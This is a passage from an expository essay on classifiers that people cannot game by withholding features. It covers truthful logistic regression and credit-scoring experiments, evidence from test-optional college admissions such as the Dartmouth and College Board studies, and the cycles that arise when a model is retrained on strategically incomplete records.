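In exchange, the points for one feature cannot depend on the others. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone with a steady job and savings, or with a guarantor and property, but not to someone with only a job and a guarantor, or only savings and property. If both good pairs reach the threshold T, the four features together are worth at least 2T. The two bad pairs contain the same four features, so one of them must be worth at least T, and the bank accepts applicants with that pair. Hill-Climbing can handle this case with two routes.

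Training starts from any permitted coefficients and repeats two operations. The first is an ordinary gradient step. For each past applicant, the bank takes the predicted probability p minus the right answer y (1 for accept, 0 for reject), multiplies it by the applicant's value for feature i, and adds up the results to get gᵢ. It then moves βᵢ a small distance η against gᵢ. The second operation, called projection, replaces any negative coefficient with 0. Together they give

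βᵢ ← max(βᵢ − η·gᵢ, 0).

Logistic regression minimises a convex function, so this procedure, unlike Hill-Climbing, cannot get stuck at a poor local solution if the steps are suitably small. The permitted coefficients it finds minimise that function but may not give the fewest mistakes.

The printed pseudocode applies the projection to the intercept β₀ too. Followed literally, this would ruin the classifier. If β₀ is at least 0 and every feature adds zero or more points, every score is at least 0 and the bank accepts everyone, including people who send an empty file. The projection should apply only to the feature coefficients. The reported experiments must have left the intercept free, because the method was often right far more than half the time, which is about how often accepting everyone would be right on the balanced data.

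Some features, such as the number of missed payments, count against an applicant, and ordinary logistic regression would give them negative coefficients. Here the projection sets those coefficients to 0, so the bank loses the information. One remedy is to add an inverted copy of the feature, λ − x, where x is the feature's value and λ is at least the largest value x can take. If x runs from 0 to 8 and λ is 8, an applicant with no missed payments gets 8 on the copy, and one with eight gets 0. An applicant who hides the number also gets 0, and so is treated the same as someone with eight missed payments.

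With both versions in the model, the feature contributes

βx + β'(λ − x) = β'λ + (β − β')x.

This can slope up or down, but it is never negative for values between 0 and λ. The guarantee depends on values staying in that range. If a new applicant has nine missed payments, the copy equals −1 and hiding may help the applicant, so the bank should treat any value above λ as λ.

The bank can also divide a feature into bins and give each bin its own yes-or-no variable. An applicant gets the points for the bin her value falls in, or none if the value is missing. With bins, the bank can give a middle range more points than both extremes, which it cannot do with an inverted copy.

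### Earlier methods

Early research on features missing at decision time considered features removed by attackers or faults. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a linear classifier against the worst deletion of up to K features from each example. For given weights, this deletion is easy to find because it removes the K features that contribute most to the right answer. They turned training into a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. In a synthetic test with twenty features, they deleted the most informative feature from a growing share of new cases. The error of an ordinary support vector machine, a common linear classifier, rose, while that of their method stayed roughly constant. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* later presented two more methods for similar faults, one based on linear programming and one on a modified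 perceptron, a simple learning algorithm.

Such methods protect a classifier by stopping it from relying too much on a few features. That helps less against a loan applicant, who can hide any number of features.

Other researchers had studied people who hide data to get a better decision. Zhang and Aytug (2016), in *Comparison of imputation methods for discriminant analysis with strategically hidden data*, concluded from an asymptotic analysis that methods designed for strategic hiding outperform conventional imputation when the training set is large enough. Zhang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Predictive Analytics with Strategically Missing Data*, came close to ideas published the following year. They predict a number, as in regression, and fill in missing values so that sources have a reason to disclose. They fit models with different sets of optional features and look for the lowest prediction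 consistent with all of them. They prove in their appendix that when feature values are non-negative, this prediction is a maximum over the models whose coefficients on the optional features are all non-negative. Hill-Climbing also takes a maximum over models with different features, and Incentive-Compatible Logistic Regression also requires non-negative coefficients.

### Why filling gaps invites withholding

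Krishnaswamy and colleagues compared their methods with two common ways of handling missing data. One is imputation, which fills each gap with a typical value. They used the average for numerical features and the most common category for the others. Imputation is still normal in credit scoring. For example, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses the median and the most common category.

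Imputation gives applicants an obvious strategy. If the average income is 40,000 and someone earns 25,000, she leaves the box empty and the bank assumes 40,000. In a logistic regression with numerical features, hiding feature i changes the score by βᵢ(μᵢ − xᵢ), where μᵢ is the average. Each applicant hides exactly those features for which this is positive, and her score becomes

β₀ + Σ max(βᵢxᵢ, βᵢμᵢ).

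The bank treats an empty file as average in every respect, and because applicants can hide everything, none of them has to score lower than that. When half the applicants deserve a loan, the average file tends to lie near the cutoff, so an applicant who hides all the bad features may need only a few good ones to pass. The more features there are, the more likely an applicant is to have those few.

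Imputation does less damage when the typical value itself counts against the applicant. Few people then gain by exchanging their own value for it.

The other baseline, reduced-feature modelling, trains a separate classifier for each combination of features that appears in the records. A new applicant is judged by the classifier that matches the features she sent. If she withholds strategically, she can choose among all the classifiers for which she has the features, so she is accepted if any of them would accept her. Hill-Climbing also takes a maximum over classifiers, but in reduced-feature modelling the bank trains them as if applicants could not choose.

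### The credit experiments

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on public credit datasets from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan, which have between 690 and 30,000 records each. They discarded records from the larger class until half the remaining cases deserved acceptance. They then removed 20% of all feature values at random to imitate naturally missing data. They trained each method on half the data, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times.

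In the honest condition, test applicants sent every value they had left. In the strategic condition, each made a best response to the classifier. The table gives the average share of correct decisions. Where an entry has two numbers, the first is for the honest condition. Truthful methods have one number because their result is the same in both conditions.

| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
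|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four features, no bins** | | | | |
| Hill-Climbing | 0.792 | 0.639 | 0.659 | 0.648 |
| Truthful regression | 0.788 | 0.654 | 0.639 | 0.499 |
| Minimum cut | 0.770 | 0.580 | 0.501 | 0.652 |
| Imputation | 0.796 / 0.791 | 0.663 / 0.580 | 0.714 / 0.660 | 0.670 / 0.618 |
| Reduced features | 0.808 / 0.545 | 0.631 / 0.508 | 0.670 / 0.511 | 0.665 / 0.590 |
| **All features, in bins** | | | | |
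| Hill-Climbing | 0.782 | 0.620 | 0.724 | 0.644 |
| Truthful regression | 0.805 | 0.653 | 0.773 | 0.667 |
| Minimum cut | 0.534 | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.550 |
| Imputation | 0.809 / 0.723 | 0.659 / 0.554 | 0.783 / 0.503 | 0.697 / 0.501 |

Truthful regression here means Incentive-Compatible Logistic Regression, and the baselines also use logistic regression. In the lower half of the table, Hill-Climbing uses 30 single features and 30 pairs of features.

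The largest contrast is on the Polish data with all 64 features binned. Imputation classifies 78.3% of cases correctly when applicants are honest, but does no better than chance when they withhold features strategically. Truthful regression classifies 77.3% correctly in both conditions. A bank that chose truthful regression over imputation would make one fewer correct decision per hundred if every applicant were honest, and 27 more if every applicant withheld strategically.

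The minimum cut does well on Taiwan's four features, which take a limited number of ordered values, but fails on Poland's four, which are continuous. With all features, it performs about as well as random guessing in every country, even when the values are binned.

Truthful regression also fails on Taiwan's four features, with an accuracy of 0.499. If higher values of the chosen features indicate more risk, the projection sets all their coefficients to 0 and every applicant gets the same decision. Inverted copies raised the accuracy to 0.671, and bins raised it to 0.646. Krishnaswamy and colleagues say that bins work better in practice, but the supplement shows a clear advantage only for Poland, where bins reached 0.773 with all features and inverted copies reached 0.538.

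Plain imputation ties with Hill-Climbing in two cases, Australia and Poland with four features. The researchers explain that the filled-in values counted against applicants in these cases, so applicants generally had no reason to hide anything. This explanation fits Australia, where strategic reporting lowered imputation's accuracy by only 0.005, better than it fits Poland, where accuracy fell from 0.714 to 0.660. Imputation tied in Poland partly because Hill-Climbing performed poorly on unbinned features. With bins, Hill-Climbing reached 0.692 and imputation fell to 0.631. A bank could not count on such a tie in advance. In Germany, imputation's accuracy under strategic reporting varied much more from run to run than Hill-Climbing's, with a standard deviation of 0.082 against 0.029.

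The supplement repeats the tests with different amounts of data missing before applicants hide anything, and even a small amount makes reduced-feature modelling much less accurate on strategic applicants. With complete records and four features, it classified 86.1% of Australian cases correctly whether or not applicants were strategic, because it rejected every combination of features that was absent from the training data. After the researchers removed 10% of the values, the training data included incomplete files, so the method no longer rejected all such files automatically. Its accuracy was still 82.7% when applicants were honest, but 54.3% when they were strategic. With 40% removed, accuracy on strategic applicants recovered to 63.1%. Krishnaswamy and colleagues attribute the poor results at low rates of missing data to classifiers trained on very few incomplete files, which gave applicants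 several easy ways to get accepted by hiding features.

Accuracy depends on the cutoff, so it understates how well imputation ranks applicants. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, is the chance that a random deserving applicant scores higher than a random undeserving one, with ties counted as half. With all features in bins, imputation's strategic accuracy in Taiwan was 0.501, but its AUC was 0.697, compared with 0.727 for truthful regression. Nearly everyone passed the cutoff, but the scores still ranked applicants fairly well. A bank that simulated withholding on its old records and raised the cutoff would recover much of the loss. In Poland it would recover less, since imputation's AUC was 0.634 and truthful regression's was 0.850.

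Accuracy can be misleading on the original, unbalanced data. About 93% of the Polish cases belong to the larger class, so a classifier that accepts everyone is about 93% accurate. Imputation and reduced-feature modelling tended to accept everyone when applicants withheld features strategically.

The researchers computed the best response of each test case rather than observing real applicants. This assumes that applicants know the classifier and make no mistakes. The researchers also assumed that applicants could hide any feature, which doesn't suit some of the data. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, describes the Taiwanese records as credit card accounts with payment history and bill amounts, which the card issuer would already have. The Polish records contain companies' financial ratios, many of which use the same figures from a company's accounts. A company that publishes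 those accounts therefore cannot easily hide just one ratio.

The missing values were artificial too. With 64 features and a 20% chance of losing each, fewer than one Polish file in a million would be complete. In real data, values tend to be missing together, and whether they are missing may be related to whether someone would repay. If the people with missing values are mostly good borrowers, a truthful classifier will make more costly mistakes than it did here.

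The applicants in the training data also hid nothing, and the only gaps were random. A bank no longer meets this condition once it retrains on applications from which people have already hidden features.

### Newer credit models

Many credit models now use gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of dementia risk, explains that popular boosting libraries don't need imputation because they treat a missing value as a separate category or do something similar. Applicants still have an incentive to withhold. If the gaps in honest records are unrelated to merit, the model scores a missing value about the same as an average one, so anyone with a worse value hides it.

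These libraries can also enforce monotonicity, so that, for example, higher debt never lowers the predicted risk. Koklev measured how much this lowered the AUC on five credit data sets, including German, Polish and Taiwanese ones. The drop ranged from almost zero to 2.9%, and on large data sets was usually less than 0.2%. But the constraints apply only to values that are present, and Koklev let the libraries handle missing ones, so the models are not necessarily truthful.

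To keep applicants from gaining by hiding features, a bank could train its trees using a method from Incentive-Compatible Logistic Regression. It would divide every feature that applicants can hide into yes-or-no bins, set all of a feature's bins to 0 when its value is missing, and require that changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the score. Hiding a feature could then never raise an applicant's score. The trees could still combine features in ways that a sum of points cannot, such as approving applicants who have either a job and savings or a guarantor and property. Koklev's results suggest that the loss in predictive performance might be modest, but it could be larger than in that study, which constrained only features with a clear economic direction.

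A bank might instead try to keep its classifier secret, since applicants can only make a best response to a rule they know. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a version of this idea in which applicants know only a set of possible classifiers and prepare for the worst of them. But secrecy can also lead to more mistakes. In Shao (2025), *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, applicants can't see the current classifier, so they respond to an average of past ones, and the decision maker can make many times more mistakes than if it had published the rule. One factor in Shao's result is the largest number of different files that can pass for the same one. When applicants can withhold features, this number can be huge, because every file can pass for an empty one. Both papers let applicants alter features in general, whereas a truthful classifier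 needs no secrecy if applicants can only withhold them.

Some people withhold data for privacy, and a truthful classifier may treat them harshly. To protect them, *I Prefer not to Say* (2022) requires that a person who declines to give optional data be judged only on the data she did give, without inferring anything from her refusal. This is compatible with truthfulness only if optional data can turn a rejection into an acceptance and never the reverse. The bank then can't use optional data to reject an applicant it would otherwise accept, which may have been its main reason for asking.

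## College applicants who may omit test scores: evidence from admissions

The credit experiments assumed that every applicant knows the classifier and responds to it perfectly. American colleges have since tested both assumptions unintentionally. Under a test-optional policy, each applicant decides whether to send an SAT or ACT score. Applicants can withhold only the score, because the college receives their grades and the rest of their file anyway, and they withhold it at the time of the decision. Dessein and colleagues report that a third of the more than 900 colleges accepting the Common Application, a shared application form, did not require scores in 2019. That share rose to 95% in 2021–22, after the pandemic had closed test centres.

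Applicants often had to guess what test-optional policies meant. *Test-optional admission during the pandemic and implications for college selectivity and enrollment* (2024), from the national association of admission counsellors (NACAC), describes test-optional colleges whose websites still "strongly encouraged" scores. In that study, 15% of the selective colleges required a score from anyone who wanted a scholarship.

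### The score a college assigns to silence

Dessein and colleagues model the policy as imputation. For each combination of grades and other visible characteristics x, the college picks a score τ(x) and treats anyone who submits no score as if she had scored τ(x). A higher score never hurts, so an applicant with true score t should submit it if t > τ(x) and withhold it otherwise. To decide, she needs to know τ(x) but not which scores the college accepts.

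Many colleges promise not to penalise applicants who send no score. Dessein and colleagues interpret this as a promise to assign those applicants τ(x) = E[t | x], the average score of everyone with the same characteristics x. The college then ignores what it could infer from an applicant's decision to withhold. If scores for a given set of grades are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it assigns 50 to anyone with those grades who sends no score. Everyone who scored 50 or below withholds, so the applicants treated as 50s actually average 25.

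The college knows this when it decides whether to accept them. The result depends on the lowest score it would want from someone with those grades if it could see every score:

| Lowest score the college wants | Decision on those who send nothing | Change from a required test |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Reject | None |
| 40 | Reject | Applicants between 40 and 50 lose a place |
| 20 | Accept | Applicants below 20 gain a place |

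An applicant in the middle row with a 45 is rejected even if she submits her score. The college treats a missing score as a 50, which is too low for admission in that row, so to be consistent it must also reject a 45. Colleges usually accept lower scores from applicants with better grades, so the promise tends to help people with excellent grades and poor scores, and to hurt people who are middling on both.

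Dessein, Frankel and Kartik prove in *The Test-Optional Puzzle* that, under fairly general conditions, a college gains nothing by letting applicants withhold test scores. A college with any test-optional policy could instead require every score, ask each applicant whether she would have withheld hers, and ignore the score if she says yes. Everyone would get the same decision as before, and the college might find a better use for the extra scores. This argument is close to the revelation principle and has similar weak points. It assumes that applicants respond optimally, that the college can commit to any rule, and that the cost of taking the test deters nobody.

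Their own explanation for the policy is social pressure. Suppose a college wants to admit everyone in a group whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, while alumni or the press would reject anyone below 40. If disagreement over each admission is measured by how far the score falls short of 40, it averages 8 points per applicant when scores are visible. When scores are hidden, the critics know only that the group averages 50, so they don't object. A college may therefore prefer a rule that makes worse use of test scores, and may not want a classifier that minimizes strategic error.

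### Which scores applicants withhold

To check whether applicants behave as the model predicts, a researcher needs to know the scores that applicants didn't send. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (McManus, Howell and Hurwitz, 2023) includes those scores because two of its three authors work for the College Board, which runs the SAT. The study links College Board records to 503,247 applications that 275,920 people made to 50 colleges for entry in autumn 2021. 44% of the applications included the applicant's SAT score.

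The study compared each applicant's score with those of students already enrolled at the college. Applicants at or above the 80th percentile submitted their scores about 90% of the time, and those with the lowest scores did so less than half the time. Applicants became more likely than not to submit at around the 25th percentile. Colleges publish the score range of the middle half of their students, so many applicants may simply have checked whether their scores fell inside it.

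Applicants also seem to have considered what score a college would assume if they withheld theirs. Among students with scores at the 25th percentile, those with grades of A or A+ sent their score in about 35% of applications, and those with a B or B− in about 75%. The imputation model predicts this, since good grades raise the assumed score.

Confident people may both submit more scores and apply to different colleges, so McManus and colleagues looked at applicants who sent their score to one college and withheld it from another. These applicants were more likely to send the score where it ranked higher. For a typical applicant in this group, each additional percentile point raised the chance of submission by 0.73 percentage points.

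Colleges promised not to penalise applicants who withheld their scores, but their websites differed in how much they stressed the value of scores. More than 90% of applicants at or above the 40th percentile submitted scores to colleges that stressed them, compared with only about 60% of those in the top half at colleges that played them down. This suggests that applicants took the wording seriously, although the colleges that stressed scores were also more selective, which could account for some of the difference.

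The pandemic provided better causal evidence, because applicants had no control over local closures. McManus and colleagues used the fall in foot traffic around high schools to measure how severely each area had shut down. Among applicants in the second to fourth tenths of the score range, those in the hardest-hit areas were 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to submit scores than those in the least affected areas. The number of neighbours who had missed the test would matter only to applicants who didn't fully trust colleges' promise not to penalise missing scores, and who hoped to pass for someone who had no chance to take the test. Advice may explain part of the effect, since counsellors in those areas may have told everyone to worry less about tests.

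On average, applicants withheld the scores that they should withhold according to the theory. Among applicants in the bottom quarter of the pool, those who withheld scores had an admission rate at least three percentage points higher than those who submitted them at 56% of the colleges, and at least three points lower at 14%. In the top quarter, those who submitted scores had a higher rate at 58% of colleges and a lower one at 18%. These raw rates don't prove that the choice to submit or withhold caused the difference. Individual applicants were much less consistent than the simulated borrowers in the credit experiments, all of whom hid exactly what it benefited them to hide. Many applicants with very low scores submitted them, and about one in ten with high scores withheld them.

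The study excludes everyone who reported an ACT score or had no SAT score. Its results therefore can't show how the policy affected applicants whose data were naturally missing, the people colleges had introduced the policy to help.

### When withholding is a mistake

McManus and colleagues found that first-generation applicants, whose parents hold no degree, responded to their relative scores in much the same way as everyone else. But the same strategy can be right for one applicant and wrong for another, as Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) found at Dartmouth College in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*. Admissions officers there compare a score with the applicant's background, so a 1400 means more from a school where few students reach 1200. In 2017 and 2018, when Dartmouth required scores, it admitted 8.0% of less advantaged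 applicants with an SAT score between 1400 and 1440, and 3.8% of more advantaged ones. Less advantaged applicants were those who were first-generation, came from a high school in the most challenged fifth, or came from a neighbourhood with below-median income.

Under the model, many less advantaged applicants should have submitted scores that other applicants were right to withhold. But when the test became optional, both groups submitted such scores about half the time. Applicants could look up the scores of enrolled students (median 1520, 25th percentile 1440), but not how the admissions office adjusted for background.

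Sacerdote and colleagues estimated how withholding test scores affected applicants' chances of admission, using scores that Dartmouth had received but not considered. Under the optional policy, 46% of applicants asked Dartmouth not to consider a score. About 19% of these, some 5,000 people, had already arranged for their scores to be sent when they took the test. Admissions officers ignored those scores, but the researchers could see them afterwards. Among less advantaged applicants with scores of 1420 or more, the estimated admission rate was 2.9% for those who withheld their score and 10.2% for those who submitted it. For first-generation applicants, the figures were 4.3% and 10.0%.

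Submitting scores may not have caused these differences. Higher scorers submit more often, so within a group that runs from 1420 to 1600, the submitters also have better scores. That can explain only part of the gap, because between 1450 and 1490 the admission rates were still 2.0% for withholders and 7.4% for submitters. More seriously, the comparison doesn't adjust for essays, recommendations or grades. If less advantaged applicants who withheld good scores also had weaker files, Dartmouth might have rejected many of them anyway. But the gap was small among applicants who were not first-generation. Between 1450 and 1490, Dartmouth admitted 2.6% of those who withheld and 3.6% of those who submitted. If withholders generally had weaker files, one would expect a wider gap there too.

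The estimate also depends on the 5,000 being typical of all who withheld, after accounting for score and background. To weight them, the researchers assumed that applicants' scores had the same distribution as before the policy. But applications had risen by 35%, and the international share had grown from 17% to 24%. I trust the direction of the result more than its exact size. The figures from 2017 and 2018, which don't depend on who chose to submit, support that direction.

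The information available to applicants may also get worse over time. *The Test-Optional Paradox*, a chart by the consultancy College Transitions, uses federal data on about 113 selective colleges. It shows that the share of students submitting SAT scores fell from 66% in 2015 to 37% in 2024, while the published 25th percentile rose from 1267 to 1401. The published range covers only students who submitted scores, so it rises when low scorers withhold theirs, and next year's applicants compare themselves with a higher standard.

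Suppose enrolled students' scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone below last year's published 25th percentile withholds. The published figure, which counts only disclosed scores, then rises from 25 to 44, 58 and 68 in successive years, and keeps climbing towards 100. Fewer people disclose each round, the opposite of unravelling. Real applicants don't follow this rule so strictly, and published scores can rise for other reasons, but McManus and colleagues also warn that disclosure may decline over time in this way.

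### Who gained and who lost

Critics of test-optional policies point out that Dartmouth overlooked talented applicants and that test scores predict performance well. SAT scores explained 22% of the variation in first-year grades at Dartmouth, compared with 9% for high school grades. They predicted first-year grades about equally well for more and less advantaged students. Without scores, a college may also rely more on recommendations, which Sacerdote and colleagues expect to favour richer applicants.

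*Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025) uses data from the largest American application platform for 2018 to 2021. Underrepresented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates, and those colleges still had more than enough high-scoring applicants. But defenders of test-optional policies can point out that elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, particularly first-generation and lower-income students. High scorers also became more likely to enrol at less selective colleges. The study can't isolate the effect of the policy because it compares years before and after the change, and the pandemic disrupted schooling, grading and family finances over the same period.

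Bennett (2021), in *Untested Admissions*, avoided that problem by comparing colleges that had gone test-optional before the pandemic with similar colleges that hadn't. The policy was associated with 3% to 4% more recipients of Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students, and 10% to 12% more first-time students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups. But colleges chose when to adopt the policy, and some may have started other diversity efforts at the same time. *Exploring Test-Optional Admissions Policies* (2025) notes that other research on diversity has had mixed results.

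The Dartmouth findings and those of Avery and colleagues are compatible because they concern different applicants. A disadvantaged student with excellent grades and a 1250 may be admitted because the college can't see her score, while another with a 1450 may be rejected because she didn't send hers. Sacerdote and colleagues suggest that lower-scoring disadvantaged applicants took some of the places that higher-scoring ones lost. Estimates of admission rates can't settle whether that is a good exchange, because the answer depends on what the college values.

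Most of the most selective colleges have dropped test-optional admissions. Columbia announced in June 2026 that it would require scores again from the 2027–28 admissions cycle, the last of the eight Ivy League universities to do so (Leton, 2026, *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID*, in the student newspaper). Yale had announced the same change in May. The University of California, which had stopped considering scores altogether, said in June that it would think about bringing them back. But Dessein and colleagues observed in late 2024 that most American colleges were still test-optional.

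### What a truthful classifier would change

A truthful classifier would have spared the less advantaged Dartmouth applicants their guesswork, because the advice to send everything would have been right for all of them. But the classifier can't protect someone who doesn't hear the advice or doesn't believe it. In the earlier one-test example, the best truthful rule accepted only applicants who showed a high score, and its error was 0.30. High scorers made up 0.35 of the population, 0.30 deserving a place and 0.05 not. If a fraction m of them withhold the score by mistake, the college wrongly rejects another 0.30m and correctly rejects another 0.05m. The error becomes

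0.30 + 0.25m.

If one high scorer in ten withholds their score, as in the study of 50 colleges, the error is 0.325. If six in ten do, the error reaches 0.45, and the college would do no worse by accepting everyone. The guarantee that strategic error equals the usual error therefore depends on applicants sending the scores they have. Better advice also doesn't help applicants who never took the test, because they have no score to send.

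A college that adopts a truthful classifier should also change what it promises applicants. Colleges usually promise that withholding a score won't hurt an applicant, but with a truthful classifier a college can promise instead that sending a score won't hurt. If a college kept both promises literally, every applicant would get the same decision with or without her score, and the score would have no effect. A college that wants to use the test must therefore give up one of them. If it keeps the promise about withholding, low scorers will hide their scores and some high scorers will hide theirs by mistake. If it keeps the promise about sending, applicants without a score may be at a disadvantage, and the college should tell them so.

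### Whether to publish the rule

Dartmouth's applicants made mistakes partly because they didn't know the rule, and keeping a rule secret can also lead the decision maker to make more mistakes. In Shao's model, applicants can't see the current classifier, so they respond to past ones, and each step back in time multiplies a classifier's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. When the decision maker corrects its rule, applicants keep responding to the old one until enough of its weight has faded. In one of the paper's worst-case examples, a decision maker makes a single mistake if it publishes its rule, but can make on the order of 1/(1 − γ) mistakes if it hides it, or about ten when γ is 0.9.

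Truthful classifiers largely avoid this delay when applicants can only withhold features. If no past rule rewarded dropping a feature, no weighted average of those rules does either, so an applicant who studies the college's history will still conclude that she should send everything. The only exception is a feature that past rules ignored. She may not bother to send it, and she will lose out if the new rule uses it.

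Keeping a classifier partly secret may make it more accurate. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, applicants who are given a list of possible classifiers change their features only if the change would satisfy every one of them. In a test on synthetic data, accuracy was 88.4% when the exact classifier was published, 94.5% when two possible classifiers were announced, and 99.2% when three were. Accuracy rose because the applicants whom the decoys discouraged from changing their features were mostly unqualified.

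The researchers designed that data to show what ambiguity can do, and the result depends on whom the uncertainty discourages. At Dartmouth, it discouraged strong applicants from sending scores that would probably have helped them. Withholding a score also imposes no burden, so applicants are not deterred, as people in the model are, by having to prepare for several rules.

Secrecy may not last, now that applicants can ask a language model what to do. Researchers simulated applicants who followed advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in five settings, including school admissions and loans. The advice improved both their scores and their real qualifications, even though the models had no access to the decision rule. Across the population, the gains were similar to or larger than those predicted for applicants who respond optimally, although individuals spread their effort more evenly than the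 theory predicts. The simulated applicants were deciding which features to improve, not which to withhold, and real applicants may ignore the advice. But the Dartmouth applicants' main problem was that they didn't know a 1400 from their school was a strong score, and a well-informed adviser could have told them.

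## Retraining on records from which applicants have withheld data

The methods described so far learn from records in which every gap is natural, not strategic. A college that retrains its classifier each year on the previous year's applications soon runs out of such records, because those applicants chose what to leave out. Krishnaswamy and colleagues excluded this case by assumption and named it as the immediate question for later work. Zhang and Conitzer likewise assumed that the people in the past records had no interest in influencing what was learned from them. Much of the newer research studies related problems, in which applicants alter their features or the college never learns some outcomes, so its results need some adaptation before they apply to withholding.

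### The retraining cycle

In the one-test example, the college at first accepts applicants with a high score or no score. Low scorers therefore hide their scores. Of the whole population, 25% now submit no score and deserve a place, while 40% submit no score and don't deserve one. The deserving share of files without a score falls from 57% to 38%.

A college that ignores withholding retrains by following the majority for each kind of file, so it now rejects files without a score. Low scorers then no longer gain by withholding their scores. If they send them, the next records contain no withheld scores, 57% of applicants without a score again appear deserving, and the college goes back to accepting them.

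| Year | College accepts | Low scorers | Deserving share of files without a score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High and none | Hide | 38% | 0.45 |
| 2 | High only | Report | 57% | 0.30 |
| 3 | High and none | Hide | 38% | 0.45 |
| 4 | High only | Report | 57% | 0.30 |

Every second year, the college's error is higher than it expected. Based on the year 2 records, from which applicants withheld nothing, it expects an error of 0.25 in year 3, but the actual error is 0.45.

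This assumes that the population is large and unchanging, and that the college uses only the latest files and rejects any kind of file it hasn't seen. It also assumes that the college learns the right decision for everyone, including the people it rejected, and that applicants know the rule and report in full when they are indifferent. If more than a quarter of low scorers left out their scores in year 2 anyway, most files without a score would still come from undeserving applicants, and the college would keep the better rule.

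Keeping all past records slows the cycle but doesn't end it. Among applicants without a score, the deserving outnumber the undeserving by 0.05 of the population in an honest year, but are outnumbered by 0.15 in a year when applicants hide scores. The college therefore needs more than three honest years to outweigh each year of hiding, so in the long run it accepts files without a score about one year in four. Its average error is about 0.34, compared with 0.375 when it uses only the latest year.

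*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar cycle when applicants can change their features by a limited amount. The perceptron adjusts a linear rule after each mistake. In the paper's example, it accepts an undeserving applicant who has moved to the position of a deserving one, then tightens the rule so much that it rejects the deserving one, then loosens it again. It repeats these two mistakes forever, although one linear rule would get every decision right.

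Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the rule causes a sufficiently small change in the data. Withholding violates the last condition, because changing only the decision on files without a score makes 30% of all applicants switch between submitting their score and withholding it.

A rule that retraining leaves unchanged may still be a bad one. Suppose a college accepted only files without a score. Every applicant would withhold their score. Since 55% of the files would come from deserving applicants, each retraining would confirm the rule, and the error would stay at 0.45.

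### Why the college can't tell who withheld

The college might try to correct its records by working out who hid a score. Statisticians classify missing data using Rubin's 1976 scheme, which *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) applies to decisions made with missing features. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap does not depend on any of the values, and missing at random if it depends only on recorded values. A hidden low score is missing not at random, because its chance of being missing depends on the score itself. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploiting the Data Gap* that in such cases it is generally impossible to learn from the data how the gaps arose.

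Two populations show why. In each cell, the first number is the share who deserve acceptance and the second is the share who deserve rejection.

| True file | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.05 |
| Low score | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| No score | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.35 |

Population A is the one from the example. Population B might arise if the test became harder and many good applicants got a "low" score. If the college accepts applicants who report "high" or "none", all low scorers hide their scores, and both populations produce the same records, with 0.30 / 0.05 for a high score and 0.25 / 0.40 for no score. A third population, in which nobody has a low score or hides anything, would also produce these records.

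The difference between the populations affects which rule the college should adopt next. In population A, the best truthful classifier accepts only high scores and has an error of 0.30, while in population B it accepts both high and low scores and has an error of 0.15. The college could not determine which of these to use from data collected under the old rule, however much it had.

Records collected under different rules are more informative. In population A, the share of files without a score rises from 35% to 65% when the college starts accepting them. If the applicant pool had stayed the same, this rise would be hard to explain without withholding. But the college can't estimate a correction once and keep using it, because who withholds depends on the rule in force.

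Retraining a model on records with withheld data, without correcting for the withholding, harms applicants who have nothing to hide. *I Prefer not to Say* trained models on data that users could choose whether to share. People who didn't share could get predictions, such as insurance quotes, that were almost 20% worse than the rest of their data justified.

### Retraining with a truthful method

Ordinary error minimisation can fail even on honest records. Zhang and Conitzer show this with three files like those for which the revelation principle failed. x₁ can pass for x₂, and x₂ for x₃, but x₁ cannot pass for x₃. Half of all applicants have x₁ and should be rejected, and the other half have x₂ and should be accepted. A method that minimises errors on the records rejects x₁ and accepts x₂. Everyone with x₁ then reports x₂, so the strategic error is 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. As before,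 the right rule accepts only x₃, which no applicant truly has but those with x₂ can report.

Their corrected principle, incentive-aware empirical risk minimisation, is to choose the rule with the least strategic error on the honest records. The number of records needed follows the bound given earlier, which depends on d, the flexibility of the rules after best responses. d can differ greatly from the rules' ordinary VC dimension. Suppose a lender wants customers with low savings, and customers can hide savings by moving money to another account. Every rule then acts as a cutoff, so d is 1 even if the lender considers all possible rules. In another example by Zhang and Conitzer, each rule accepts exactly one file, and the ordinary dimension is 1, but d can be arbitrarily large.

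When applicants can only drop features, the minimum cut puts this principle into practice. It also ends the retraining cycle, even if the first records are dishonest. Whatever records the college feeds into it, the minimum cut returns a truthful classifier. Applicants who report in full when indifferent then send complete files, so the second retraining uses honest records and finds the best truthful classifier. Later retrainings find it again. (The college must also keep the rule truthful for kinds of file missing from its records.)

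In population A, the first retraining already gives the best rule. In population B, the rule from the first retraining accepts only high scores. Low scorers then send their scores, and the rule from the second retraining accepts them too. The error falls from 0.45 to 0.30 and then to 0.15, so distorted records can be useful as a first step. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) also find that retraining on samples distorted by earlier predictions can improve the guarantees for new cases.

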